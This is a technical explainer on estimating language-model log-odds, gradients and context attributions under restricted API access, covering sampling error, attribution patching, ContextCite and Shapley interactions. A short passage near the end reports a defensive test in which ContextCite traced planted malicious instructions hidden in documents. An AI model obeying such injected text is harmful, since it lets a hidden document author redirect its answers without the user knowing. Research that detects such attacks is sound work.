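Most substitutes compare estimates from two prompts, so the errors of both contribute to the error of the difference. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.33, the difference has a standard error of √2 × 0.33, or about 0.47. That is small enough to detect that deleting a sentence lowers the log-odds by 2 or 3, but too large to detect an effect of 0.2. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.1, half the size of that effect, takes about 2,200 samples of each prompt.

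The museum example is slightly worse because "Yes" has a probability of only 0.045. A hundred samples contain on average about 90 "No" replies and 4.5 "Yes" replies, and other replies make up the rest. The standard error of the log-odds between "No" and "Yes" is therefore √(1/90 + 1/4.5), or about 0.48, and comes mainly from the rarer answer. In about one in a hundred such experiments, no "Yes" appears and the estimated log-odds are infinite.

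Estimating the probability of a rare answer by sampling takes too many samples to be practical. With n samples, the relative error for an answer of probability p is roughly 1/√(np), so an answer with a probability of 0.001 needs about 100,000 samples for a relative error of 10%. With 100 samples, there is a 90% chance of never seeing it. Sampling is also impractical for whole sentences, since a particular ten-word sentence may have a probability far below one in a billion.

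Finding the log-odds takes far fewer queries if the interface reveals the log-probability of the sampled token, even if it reveals no others. A reply of "No" comes with its log-probability, log(0.90). The researcher then repeats the query until "Yes" appears, which takes 22 attempts on average, and reads off log(0.045). Subtracting the second value from the first gives log-odds of 3.0 for "No" over "Yes", without sampling error.

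Providers' settings further limit counting. Anthropic's compatibility interface returns one reply per request and ignores the seed, a number that would make random choices repeatable. Claude 4.7 and later models also reject any temperature below 1. This doesn't distort the counts, because a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, whereas a temperature of 0 would give the most likely answer every time. The top_p setting is a more serious obstacle. It keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a cut-off, drops the others and rescales the probabilities of those that remain. These Claude models accept only a top_p of 0.99, and a sample response in Cloudflare's *GPT-5.6 Sol* shows 0.98.

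Suppose the cut-off is 0.98 and the model gives "No" a probability of 0.985 and "Yes" 0.01. "No" passes the cut-off alone, so every reply will be "No". The true log-odds are 4.6, but the researcher cannot distinguish them from 10 or 20 by counting replies, however many they collect. Tokens that remain after the cut-off keep their ratios, so the log-odds in the museum example would be unaffected.

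All these formulas assume that the probabilities stay fixed while the researcher collects the sample. If the provider changes the model, or spreads requests over machines that behave differently, the real error is larger. Alternating the two prompts helps, because a gradual change then affects both about equally. The researcher can also check the assumption by splitting a large sample into batches of 100. At p = 0.9, the batch estimates should have a standard deviation of about 0.03, and a much larger spread suggests that the variation is not due to chance alone.

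### When the model reasons before it answers

A model that reasons first does not have a single log-probability for its answer. It samples a chain of reasoning r, then answers in the light of it, so the probability of answer a to prompt x is an average over all the chains it might have generated:

P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(a | x, r), summed over every possible r

Suppose 90% of the chains on the museum prompt conclude that the museum is shut, and the model then gives "No" a probability of 0.999. The other 10% do not apply the rule about Mondays, and "No" gets 0.001. A log-probability returned with one reply would imply log-odds of +6.9 or −6.9, depending on the chain. The overall probability of "No" is about 0.90, or log-odds of 2.2. Averaging the log-odds from many replies would give 5.5, not 2.2.

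Counting final answers estimates the 0.90 directly, and access to the weights would hardly improve the estimate. A researcher inside the company could average the exact probabilities after each of 100 sampled chains, but in this example the standard error would still be 0.03, because nearly all the uncertainty is in which chain the model generates. For reasoning models, counting is therefore more the normal method than a substitute, although each sample costs more. The result is harder to interpret than log-odds after a fixed text, which are a projection of one internal vector, because it averages over thousands of different chains.

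### Asking for a judgement

A researcher can ask the model whether a sentence is a good one instead of estimating how likely the model is to produce it. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, systematically compared such questions, which they call metalinguistic because the questions are about language, with the probabilities themselves. In their example, theiru direct method compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". The metalinguistic method quotes the same opening in a question about which word is most likely to come next, then compares the probabilities of the same two words after the question. If the model's answers perfectly reflected its own predictions, the two methods would give identical results.

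They used four tasks:

| Task | Direct measurement | Question to the model | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | Probability of the sentence's real last word | Which word comes next? | 384 simple factual sentences, 222 news items |
| Word comparison | "The archer released the arrow" against "… interview" | Which of these two words is likelier? | 395 pairs |
| Sentence judgement | "Every child has studied" against "Every child have studied" | Is this a good English sentence? (each one separately) | 735 pairs |
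| Sentence comparison | As for sentence judgement | Which of these two sentences is better? | The same 735 pairs |

Each question came in three wordings. The models were three sizes of the open model Flan-T5 (80 million to 3 billion parameters) and three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series.

The direct method nearly always did best. The exceptions included the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted words better when given an instruction. The two methods agreed less when the task was less like word prediction and when more text separated the sentence from the answer. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure on a metalinguistic question is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the linguistic knowledge.

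The sentence-judgement task overstates the gap because the direct method only has to rank two sentences, while the question requires a correct "Yes" to one and a correct "No" to the other. A model that leans towards "Yes" gets half marks even if it always gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability of "Yes". Sentence comparison removes this disadvantage. Every model that had scored above chance did better on the comparison questions, but the direct method generally remained more accurate.

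In another respect, the study makes asking questions look more accurate than it would be for someone who sees only text. Hu and Levy scored the answers by their token probabilities, which a customer of Claude cannot see. They therefore measured only the loss from asking a question instead of reading a probability, not the sampling error that text-only users also face.

The result may not carry over to current models. Hu and Levy could not include ChatGPT or GPT-4, whose interfaces gave no token probabilities at the time, and their prompts had no worked examples, which might have helped. Their preliminary test in Mandarin gave the opposite result, with GPT-3.5 scoring 0.6 on sentence comparison by the direct method and 0.8 with the questions. They suggest that a model trained mainly on English may score isolated Chinese sentences poorly and benefit from the extra Chinese text in the question.

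In *Inside-Out*, questions also ranked factual answers better than probabilities did. The two findings are compatible. The probability of "Volvo Buses" depends on how common that wording is as well as on whether it is true, so it is a poor measure of what the model encodes about the manufacturer. In a pair of sentences that differ by one word, most of the effect of wording cancels out. Questions may therefore be better than probabilities for judging facts, but they do not recover the probability if that is what the researcher needs.

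### Asking for a number

A researcher can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This figure is easy to confuse with how often the model gives the same answer and how often its answers are right. On the museum prompt, a model might answer "No" in 90 runs out of 100 and state that it is 99% sure, while its answers to questions of this kind might be right 70% of the time. A stated confidence of 70% would be well calibrated and would help someone decide which answers to check. To substitute for a log-probability, the stated confidence would have to match the 90%.

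Michaelov and colleagues argue that nothing guarantees such a match. In their example of medical diagnosis, a model can list its three most likely diagnoses with a probability for each, but it generates those figures as text and has no direct access to its own output distribution. They do not support this argument with measurements, and the stated figures could still vary with the actual probabilities, because the model can draw on the activations behind its answer, as it can for any follow-up question. But in the previous section, a single follow-up question gave uneven results even for correctness, which is an easier target.

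Researchers have to test on each model whether its stated probabilities match its actual ones. Where the interface returns log-probabilities, they can compare the two over a few hundred questions. On Claude, they have to compare the stated probability with how often the answer appears in repeated samples, and 100 samples are enough to tell a stated 99% from an actual 90%. Near certainty, even accurate whole-number percentages are too coarse. The log-odds rise by 2.3 between 99% and 99.9%, so a model that rounds to whole numbers could report 99% before and after a deletion that had a large effect.

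## Can forward passes alone replace gradients?

Software normally computes the gradient of the museum example's log-odds with a backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output back through every operation in the model. A researcher can estimate the same derivative using only forward passes, which are ordinary runs from input to output, by shifting the vector for "shut" slightly and running the model again. This works only if the interface allows the shift and reports the output precisely enough.

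### From a slope to a finite difference

Let x be a vector with d entries and f(x) the log-odds that the model computes from it. The gradient ∇f(x) lists the d slopes of f, one for each entry. For a direction u of length 1, the slope along u is the dot product ∇f(x)·u. A central difference estimates this slope from two forward passes:

(f(x + εu) − f(x − εu)) / 2ε

where ε is the size of the step. In exact arithmetic, the estimate approaches the true slope as ε shrinks.

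Anyone who can write to a model's embeddings or activations can take such steps directly. This usually requires an open model, where gradients are also available, so the reason to avoid them is the computing resources they require. *ZOIF* (2026) selects training data by estimating how each example influences a model. It uses only forward passes because backpropagation has to keep gradients and intermediate activations in memory.

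Images also allow small steps, even on a closed model, because a customer can make one pixel slightly brighter and send the picture again. The steps cannot be arbitrarily small, since ordinary image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, and a provider may resize or compress the picture before the model processes it.

A customer who can only send text cannot change the model's input vectors by small enough amounts to estimate a gradient. Replacing "shut" with "closed" moves x from one token's vector to another's, and no text corresponds to the points in between. *Shapley in Context* (2026), a study of how to explain models that classify financial language, raises this problem with attribution methods that use derivatives, and adds that turning words into continuous vectors may not preserve the relationships among them. The customer can still measure how much the replacement changes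 the output, but that change equals the slope times the distance only if f is linear between the two vectors. Researchers with text-only access can therefore measure the effects of swapping or deleting words, but they cannot recover the gradient.

### The cost of a whole gradient

If x has 4,096 entries, estimating the slopes one entry at a time takes two forward passes per entry, or 8,192 for that one vector. The museum prompt has about 27 tokens, so estimating the gradient with respect to all their embeddings would take about 220,000 forward passes. A backward pass computes all of these slopes together, using a small multiple of the compute needed for one forward pass.

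A common attempt to economise uses random directions. The researcher draws n vectors u₁, …, uₙ whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, measures the slope along each, and averages:

ĝ = (1/n) Σ (∇f(x)·uᵢ) uᵢ

This estimate is correct on average, but each random vector also adds noise in all the other directions. The expected squared length of ĝ is ‖∇f(x)‖² (n + d + 1)/n, so with few directions the noise makes it far longer than the true gradient. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, is therefore about

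√(n / (n + d + 1))

If the random directions are orthonormal (perpendicular to each other and of length 1), the cosine is about √(n/d) for n up to d.

| Directions | Forward passes | Cosine, Gaussian directions | Cosine, orthonormal directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 17,500 | 35,000 | 0.90 | not applicable |

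Estimating a high-dimensional gradient takes many forward passes, even with random directions. With Gaussian directions, reaching a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the true gradient takes more than four times as many passes as measuring every entry separately. About 3,300 orthonormal directions, or 6,600 passes, reach the same similarity, which is only a fifth fewer passes than measuring every entry. A few hundred passes will not give a good estimate of the whole gradient unless the researcher knows something about its structure in advance.

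Most questions can be answered without the whole gradient. Measuring how sensitive the log-odds are to a steering vector requires only the slope along that vector, which takes two forward passes whatever the value of d. Measuring sensitivity to fifty features from a sparse autoencoder takes 100 passes. Scoring each token of the museum prompt takes 54 passes if the researcher chooses beforehand a direction in which to shift each token's vector, such as towards the average embedding. These slopes are as accurate as the arithmetic allows because no random directions add noise.

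*ZOO-Prune* (2025), which removes unimportant image tokens from vision-language models to save computation, also needs less than a full gradient. It scores the tokens using central differences along Gaussian directions, and the resulting gradient estimate can rank them usefully even if most of its entries are inaccurate.

### How small should the step be?

A large step measures the average slope over a stretch where f may curve. A small step produces a small change in the output, which noise can hide. If M is a bound on the third derivative of f along u, curvature causes an error of at most Mε²/6. If each measured output may be wrong by up to δ, the difference between the two outputs may be wrong by 2δ, and dividing by 2ε gives an error of δ/ε. The total is at most

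Mε²/6 + δ/ε

and it is smallest at

ε = (3δ/M)^(1/3)

With this step size, the bound equals Mε²/2. *On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations* (2021) applies the same rule to noisy functions, setting δ to the standard deviation of the noise. The table uses M = 1.

| Output noise δ | Best step | Error at the best step | Error at a step of 0.0144 |
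|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 6.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.048 | 0.69 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0144 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

If the true slope is 1, an estimate made with the best step size can be off by about 5% when the noise is 0.01, and by about 0.01% when the noise is 0.000001. The step size that works best with nearly exact outputs gives an error of 69% when the noise is 0.01. A customer whose log-odds vary between 2.9 and 3.1 when they repeat the same query has noise of about 0.1, so their estimated slope may be wrong by 22% even with the best step size.

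In practice M is unknown, and δ may be too. *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (2021) describes a search that adjusts the step until the two kinds of error balance, but it requires knowing the noise level first. Repeating a query reveals random noise but not rounding error, which may be identical every time.

Rounding is a serious problem for language models because many of them run in 16-bit arithmetic. The common format bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32 it can represent only multiples of 0.125, so if the logits of "No" and "Yes" are in that range, their difference changes only in jumps of 0.125. A step that should raise the log-odds by 0.02 will usually appear to have no effect, and will occasionally appear to raise them by 0.125. In float16, another 16-bit format, the spacing in this range is about 0.016,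 and in 32-bit arithmetic it is about 0.000002. The last two rows of the table therefore approximate the difference between float16 and 32-bit outputs, not counting rounding inside the network.

Rounding also affects the input. A direction of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions has entries of about 1/64, so a step of 0.3 changes each entry by about 0.005. Near 3, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.016 apart, so adding 0.005 to an activation entry of that size leaves it unchanged. If this happens to most entries, the step goes in a different direction from the one the researcher chose. If it happens to all of them, the two forward passes are identical and the estimated slope is zero. Running the model in 32-bit arithmetic removes most of these problems, but customers of a closed model cannot choose its precision. Low precision affects backward passes less severely, because they do not subtract two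 nearly equal outputs and divide by a small number.

### An image explainer that estimates gradients

In *On Gradient-Like Explanation Under a Black-Box Setting*, Cai and Wunder (2024) tested whether queries could produce explanations as good as those from true gradients. They worked with image classifiers and imitated integrated gradients, a white-box method that averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image to the real one. The baseline, such as a black square or a blurred copy of the picture, represents missing information.

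Their method, GEEX, repeatedly picks a random point on this path, adds Gaussian noise to every pixel and queries the classifier. If x is the image, b the baseline, α a random number between 0 and 1, and e the noise with standard deviation σ, the attribution of pixel k is

(xₖ − bₖ) × average of f(b + α(x − b) + e) · eₖ/σ²

The average is large when the classifier's confidence rises and falls with the noise in pixel k. GEEX also queries the classifier with the sign of each noise pattern reversed. Each pair of queries gives a central difference along a random direction, but the steps are large. Cai and Wunder set σ to 1.0 for small greyscale images and 0.3 for photographs, so they estimated the slope of a heavily smoothed version of the classifier.

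Each explanation took 5,000 queries. Its score was the average fraction of the classifier's confidence lost as pixels were replaced with the baseline in order of attribution. A higher score means that the explanation identified pixels whose removal mattered.

| Images | Integrated gradients (white-box) | GEEX | RISE (black-box masking) | Smoothed gradient (white-box) | Estimated gradient, no path | Random order |
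|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 0.943 | 0.947 | 0.910 | 0.884 | 0.883 | 0.309 |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothing | 0.928 | 0.935 | 0.893 | 0.840 | 0.838 | 0.357 |
| ImageNet, photographs | 0.881 | 0.795 | 0.766 | 0.378 | 0.381 | 0.400 |

GEEX matched integrated gradients on the small images and fell behind on photographs, as the cosine formula suggests. With 2,500 pairs of queries at a single point, the formula would give a cosine of about 0.87 for the small images, which have 784 pixels, but only 0.10 for the photographs, which have about 268,000 colour values. GEEX did better on photographs than that figure implies, perhaps because Cai and Wunder blurred the noise so that neighbouring pixels changed together, which reduces the number of independent directions. Its score on photographs approached that of integrated gradients with more queries.

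The size of the gap also depends on how pixels are deleted. When Cai and Wunder replaced deleted pixels in the photographs with random noise, GEEX scored 0.906 and integrated gradients scored 0.916, but deleting pixels in random order already scored 0.743. These scores depend only on how each method ranks the pixels, not on the values it assigns to them.

The columns for the two plain gradients show a separate problem. The estimated gradient almost exactly matched the white-box gradient's score, but on photographs both did slightly worse than random deletion. Cai and Wunder attribute this to saturation. In their illustration, the output is a sigmoid function of a single input. When the input is large, the curve is nearly flat, so its slope is close to zero even though the input is responsible for the whole output. More queries would only make the estimate of that uninformative slope more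 precise.

Their later method, *GEFA* (Cai, Ardoin and Wunder, 2025), estimates a proxy gradient instead. It recovers Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a feature over many combinations of the other features, so the result is a finite effect and no longer a local slope.

Most work that estimates gradients from forward passes on language models has had other aims, such as selecting training data in *ZOIF*. *ZOIF* perturbs the model's weights along K random directions and compares each result with the same unperturbed run, so it takes K + 1 forward passes instead of 2K. *ZOIF* notes that, at a finite step, the average estimate is the gradient of a smoothed function, which generally differs from the gradient of the original function. This caveat also applies to GEEX.

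### When a finite change is the better answer

The function f(x) = min(x, 1) is a simple example of saturation. Its output rises with x up to 1 and then stays there. If x moves from 3 to 0, the output falls by 1. The slope at 3 is zero, so multiplying it by the distance predicts no change. The slope just above 0 is 1, which predicts a fall of 3. Running the function at both points and subtracting gives the actual change.

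Activation patching does the same inside a network. Let a be an activation in the Monday run and v its difference from the corresponding activation in the Tuesday run. Patching measures

f(a + v) − f(a)

with one extra forward pass for each component and no gradients. Attribution patching estimates the same effect as ∇f(a)·v. Here the gradient method is the substitute, and researchers use it because one backward pass covers every component. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads (parallel units within an attention module), so patching each head separately takes 1,024 forward passes for every prompt. For neurons or the connections between components, the number is far larger.

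The difference between the two methods is

½ vᵀHv + higher-order terms

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f at a. Attribution patching is exact if f is a straight line along v, and becomes less reliable as the line bends.

Attribution patching approximates activation patching better in some models than in others. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports a weak correlation between the two methods' scores for connections (R² = 0.27), with attribution patching overestimating the effects about twofold. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the methods on two robot-control models and found a correlation of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, which is indistinguishable from no relationship. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two ways in which attribution patching can give an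 important component a low score, but they still found it much better than the other fast approximations they tried.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the method's error for 14 combinations of model and task. The average error on the five components with the largest true effects was between 7% and 69% of the range of all the true effects. The curvature came mainly from the rest of the network, not the component itself. Depending on the model, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

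They then added the term ½vᵀHv, which takes a second backward pass. A more careful version divides the patch into five steps and corrects each one. The table gives some of the results for attention heads. In the name task, the model must finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to".

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five-step correction |
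|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The corrections worked well on names in two of the models but barely reduced the error on facts. On Pythia, a single correction doubled the error because the patch was too large for the second-order formula. Estimating the curvature by finite differences also failed on Pythia, although it worked where patches were small.

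Zhang and Wang propose screening all components with attribution patching, flagging the suspicious ones and correcting the gradients only for those. By their own count, the corrections take two to ten backward passes for each head on each prompt. Activation patching measures the effect of the same head in one forward pass, with no approximation error. Patching the flagged heads therefore seems to take less compute and be more accurate than correcting their gradients.

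Large errors in the estimates may barely change which components a researcher selects. On the GPT-2 name task, attribution patching recovered 19 of the 20 most important heads. It missed the 7th most important head because its estimate was 4.4 times too low, which moved it to 27th place. A researcher listing the main components would have an almost correct list, but one studying how the model detects repeated names would have missed a head already known for that function.

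### Combining a gradient with a few exact measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses activation patching to correct the gradient estimates. Within a single prompt, the errors of attribution patching often have the same sign across many components. The paper's method, GUIDED-AP, computes all the estimates with a backward pass. It then patches a small sample of components, some with large estimates and some with small ones, and shifts the estimate for every unmeasured component by the median error in the sample. It uses the remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

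Correcting the estimates with exact measurements from a representative sample reduced the average error in Gemma 2 9B by 17% to 26%, compared with a method that took the same time but spent all its measurements on the largest estimates. This used 256 exact measurements in each layer of 14,336 neurons. In Qwen3-32B, the reduction was 14% to 18%, with measurements on about 1% of the neurons. The sample has to be representative. Shifting the other estimates by the median error of the components with the largest estimates made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

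Numerical precision affected even these comparisons. Zhang and colleagues computed the reference effects in 32-bit arithmetic. When they rescored the same Gemma estimates with a 64-bit calculation at the output, the improvement was 10% to 23%. Most neurons have such small effects that errors in the seventh significant digit can change how much better one method appears than another.

They also tried learning each component's typical error from earlier prompts, so that new prompts would need no patching. This reduced the error in the components' average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but increased it by 52% on the names task with Qwen2.5-7B. A correction learned from one set of prompts can therefore make the estimates worse on another, and the only way to check is to run a few forward passes on the new prompts.

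### Do exact effects find better circuits?

A circuit is the set of components and connections that produces a behaviour. In *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether activation patching, which is meant to measure the true effect of each component, is the best way to find one. They scored every connection in a model by several methods, kept the highest-scoring ones and replaced the activity on the rest with activity from a contrasting prompt. They repeated this for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and measured how far each circuit's behaviour was from the full model's, with 0 being the best score.

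| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Attribution patching averaged along a path | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Activation patching was narrowly the best method on GPT-2 but did much worse than its approximation on Qwen. It was the worst method on a model that Mueller and colleagues had trained to contain a known circuit, where it distinguished the circuit's connections from the others less well than random scores did. They could not run it on the two larger models because it would have taken too long.

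They offer two explanations. Activation patching was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, which makes its average scores noisier. It also measures each connection on its own, while testing a circuit removes many at once. If f = min(a + b, 1) and a = b = 1, setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, so both have an exact effect of zero and a researcher would discard both. But setting both to 0 reduces the output to 0. Averaging the gradient while both inputs move together from 1 to 0 gives each input half of the change, so a path method can detect redundant components that exact patching misses.

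Redundancy cannot explain the whole result, however. Plain attribution patching takes the gradient at the starting point, where the gradient is zero for both inputs in this example, yet it still did far better than activation patching on Qwen. Activation patching's smaller number of examples may therefore have mattered more. A fair test would give both methods the same examples, which should be feasible on a model as small as Qwen 2.5 0.5B.

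RelP, a different rule for passing scores back through the network, can also improve on the plain gradient. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaced the gradients in the benchmark's two best attribution methods with RelP, and reports that RelP works well on Llama 3.1 for connections between large modules. RelP also requires full access to the model.

### Using gradients to predict deletions

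For prompts too, researchers may want the effect of a finite change and use the gradient to approximate it. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the output would change if each token of a prompt were removed in turn. Measuring this directly takes n forward passes for n tokens. To use fewer, the method gives each token a continuous weight from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully removed) and applies it by gradually masking the attention to that token. The output then has a derivative with respect to each weight. Linear extrapolation from the starting point can underestimate the effect of full removal, so the method also estimates higher-order terms along random directions and computes the exact deletion for the tokens where the likely error is largest.

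If the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, the number of model evaluations needed to reach a target error η is proportional to √(log(1/η))/η and does not depend on prompt length. Ignoring the unknown constant, an error of 0.01 takes about 215 evaluations, each with a backward pass. This could save a lot of computation on a 100,000-token prompt. The museum prompt has only 27 tokens, so 28 ordinary forward passes give the exact effect of deleting each one, and a customer who receives log-probabilities for both answers can run them through an API.

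## Can deleting parts of a prompt show what a model relied on?

A customer who cannot obtain a gradient can still delete a sentence, send the prompt again and see how far the answer moves. This method is leave-one-out deletion. If L is the log-odds of "No" against "Yes", the score of sentence i is

score(i) = L(whole prompt) − L(prompt without sentence i)

Suppose a model gives these values on the museum prompt:

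| Deleted text | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | |
| "The museum opens at ten." | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| "It stays shut on Mondays." | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| "Today is Monday." | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Both sentences about Monday | 0.1 | 2.9 for the pair |

The first sentence has a slightly negative score because it pushes the answer towards "Yes". The other two score 2.9 each, since concluding that the museum is shut requires both the rule and the date. Their scores add up to 5.8, but deleting both sentences lowers the log-odds by only 2.9. Each score is therefore correct for deleting that sentence alone, but doesn't show the effect of deleting several sentences together.

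### When two sentences repeat each other

Leave-one-out overstates the combined effect of sentences that affect the answer only together, and it can miss the effect of repeated information. For example, a passage might contain both "The museum is shut today" and "A sign on the museum door says it is closed today". The log-odds of "No" are 4 with either sentence or both, and −1 with neither. Deleting just one sentence leaves the log-odds at 4, so each sentence scores 0, even though deleting both would change the model's answer to "Yes".

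Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by averaging each sentence's effect over every order of adding the sentences to the prompt. If the first sentence goes in first, it raises the log-odds by 5 and the second adds nothing. In the other order, the second sentence adds 5 and the first adds nothing. Each sentence therefore has a Shapley value of 2.5, and the two values add up to the total effect.

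Calculating exact Shapley values for n sentences takes 2ⁿ queries, one for each subset of the sentences. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) did this for five components of an agent's instructions, which have only 32 subsets. A passage of 98 sentences has about 3 × 10²⁹ subsets.

### Fitting a simple model to random deletions

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) introduced in *CONTEXTCITE*, needs far fewer queries because it deletes many sentences at once. It works in four steps:

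1. Keep each sentence with probability 1/2 and delete the rest. Repeat this to get, say, 32 shortened prompts.
2. For each shortened prompt, calculate p, the probability that the model would generate its original answer.
3. Convert p to log(p/(1 − p)). This is the logit transform, which is not the same thing as the model's raw logits. It turns a number between 0 and 1 into one that can take any value, which suits a linear fit better.
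4. Fit a linear model that predicts the transformed value from which sentences were present. The weight of each sentence is its score.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and so sets most of them to zero. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. If k of d sentences matter, the number of shortened prompts needed grows roughly as k log d. In one example, 32 shortened prompts were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

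On the museum prompt, the transform gives log(0.90/0.10), or 2.2, for the original answer. This is lower than the log-odds of 3.0 because the transform compares "No" with every other reply, not just with "Yes".

ContextCite handles the pair of repeated sentences better than leave-one-out does. If the transformed value is 4 with both sentences or either one alone, and −1 with neither, a linear fit without the penalty gives each sentence a weight of 2.5, the same as its Shapley value. But no linear model can reproduce all four values. This one predicts 5.25 with both sentences, 2.75 with one and 0.25 with neither, so each prediction is off by 1.25.

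The method fails when the same information is repeated more often. If any one of ten sentences is enough for the answer, each has a Shapley value of 0.5, but its expected weight in the linear fit is only 5/2⁹, or about 0.01. A random prompt omits all ten sentences once in 1,024 times, so 32 prompts have about a 3% chance of including one that does. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that the linear fit may fail when many sources contain the same information, and suggest checking its predictions on deletions that the fit did not use. In this example, the problem would almost certainly go undetected in that check too. A single query with the whole passage deleted would reveal it, because the answer would change even though no sentence had a noticeable score.

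Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, gradient size, average attention and the similarity in meaning between each sentence and the answer. They used two open models and up to 1,000 examples from each of three benchmarks. They measured how much the answer's log-probability fell after deleting the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences, and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random deletions. With 32 shortened prompts, ContextCite consistently matched or outperformed the alternatives. Average attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

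No method can beat leave-one-out at finding the single most damaging deletion, because it tries them all, but it needs one query per sentence. Contexts averaged 166 sentences in one benchmark, 42 in another and 32 in a third, so ContextCite saved many queries on the first and none on the third.

Both measures define importance as the effect of deletion, which favours methods that delete. A gradient can measure local sensitivity accurately and still score badly on them. The results therefore show that gradients and attention poorly predict the effect of deletion, not that their values are wrong.

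Another experiment tested whether ContextCite could locate malicious instructions hidden in a document. According to the paper, it ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. That holds for Llama-3-8B, where it did so in 90 of 91 successful attacks, but on Phi-3-mini the rate was 90% for handwritten attacks and 85% for attacks found by optimisation, in sets of about 20 each. Some misses occurred when the attack had only partly worked, such as when an instruction to mention 10-ball pool changed one detail of an otherwise normal answer.

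ContextCite needs no activations or gradients, but step 2 requires the probability of a fixed text under a changed prompt. Users of closed models cannot request the log-probability of a chosen text, so the method as described works on those models only for very short answers whose tokens stay in the list of top tokens.

### Finding interactions with fewer queries

A Shapley value of 2.5 does not reveal whether two sentences repeat each other or need each other. If the log-odds were 4 with both sentences and −1 otherwise, each would again get 2.5. The interaction between the sentences distinguishes the two cases:

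I(A, B) = L(both) − L(A only) − L(B only) + L(neither)

This is 4 − 4 − 4 − 1 = −5 for the repeated sentences and 4 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 5 for two sentences that have an effect only together. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a study of robot control models, averages the same difference over many combinations of the other inputs. It treats a positive value as consistent with complementary inputs, and a negative value as consistent with redundancy or with one input suppressing the other.

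A prompt of three sentences has only eight subsets, so a researcher can calculate every interaction exactly. A prompt of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs and far more groups of three or more. *SPEX* (2025) searches for the few interactions that matter, and researchers used it to debug reasoning errors in the closed model GPT-4o mini. However, it needs about 20,000 queries to find interactions of up to five parts among 100.

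*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of queries about tenfold. It builds on the observation that when a group of words interacts strongly, its smaller subgroups usually do too. Boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, are good at learning this pattern. ProxySPEX hides random parts of the input, trains the trees to predict the model's output, and reads the interactions off the trees. On four datasets, it reproduced the model's outputs under new deletions about 15% to 25% more faithfully than a LASSO fit. ProxySPEX also kept improving with more queries after the LASSO fit had stopped, which suggests that the interactions are real rather than fitted noise.

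In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), Thies, Baniecki and colleagues also fit trees, but calculate the interactions from them much faster. Their method, ProxySHAP, had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. The trees never match the model perfectly, so ProxySHAP can add a correction estimated from their errors. This correction reliably improved scores for single parts of an input but sometimes made interaction scores worse, because its noise grows quickly with the number of parts interacting. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts.

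For a short passage, simpler checks may be enough. Deleting each pair of sentences in turn from a ten-sentence passage takes 45 queries and would reveal any two that repeat each other.

### Predicting deletions from attention

The queries are a recurring cost, because ContextCite has to start again for every new prompt. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid this by using the model's internals. Their method, AT2, scores a source s as

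score(s) = Σ θₗₕ · Aₗₕ(s), summed over every layer l and attention head h

where Aₗₕ(s) is the attention weight that the head places on the source's tokens while the model generates the answer. The coefficient θₗₕ sets how much that head counts. AT2 learns the coefficients once, by predicting the effects of random deletions on 2,000 training examples with 32 deletions each. Training therefore costs about 64,000 forward passes.

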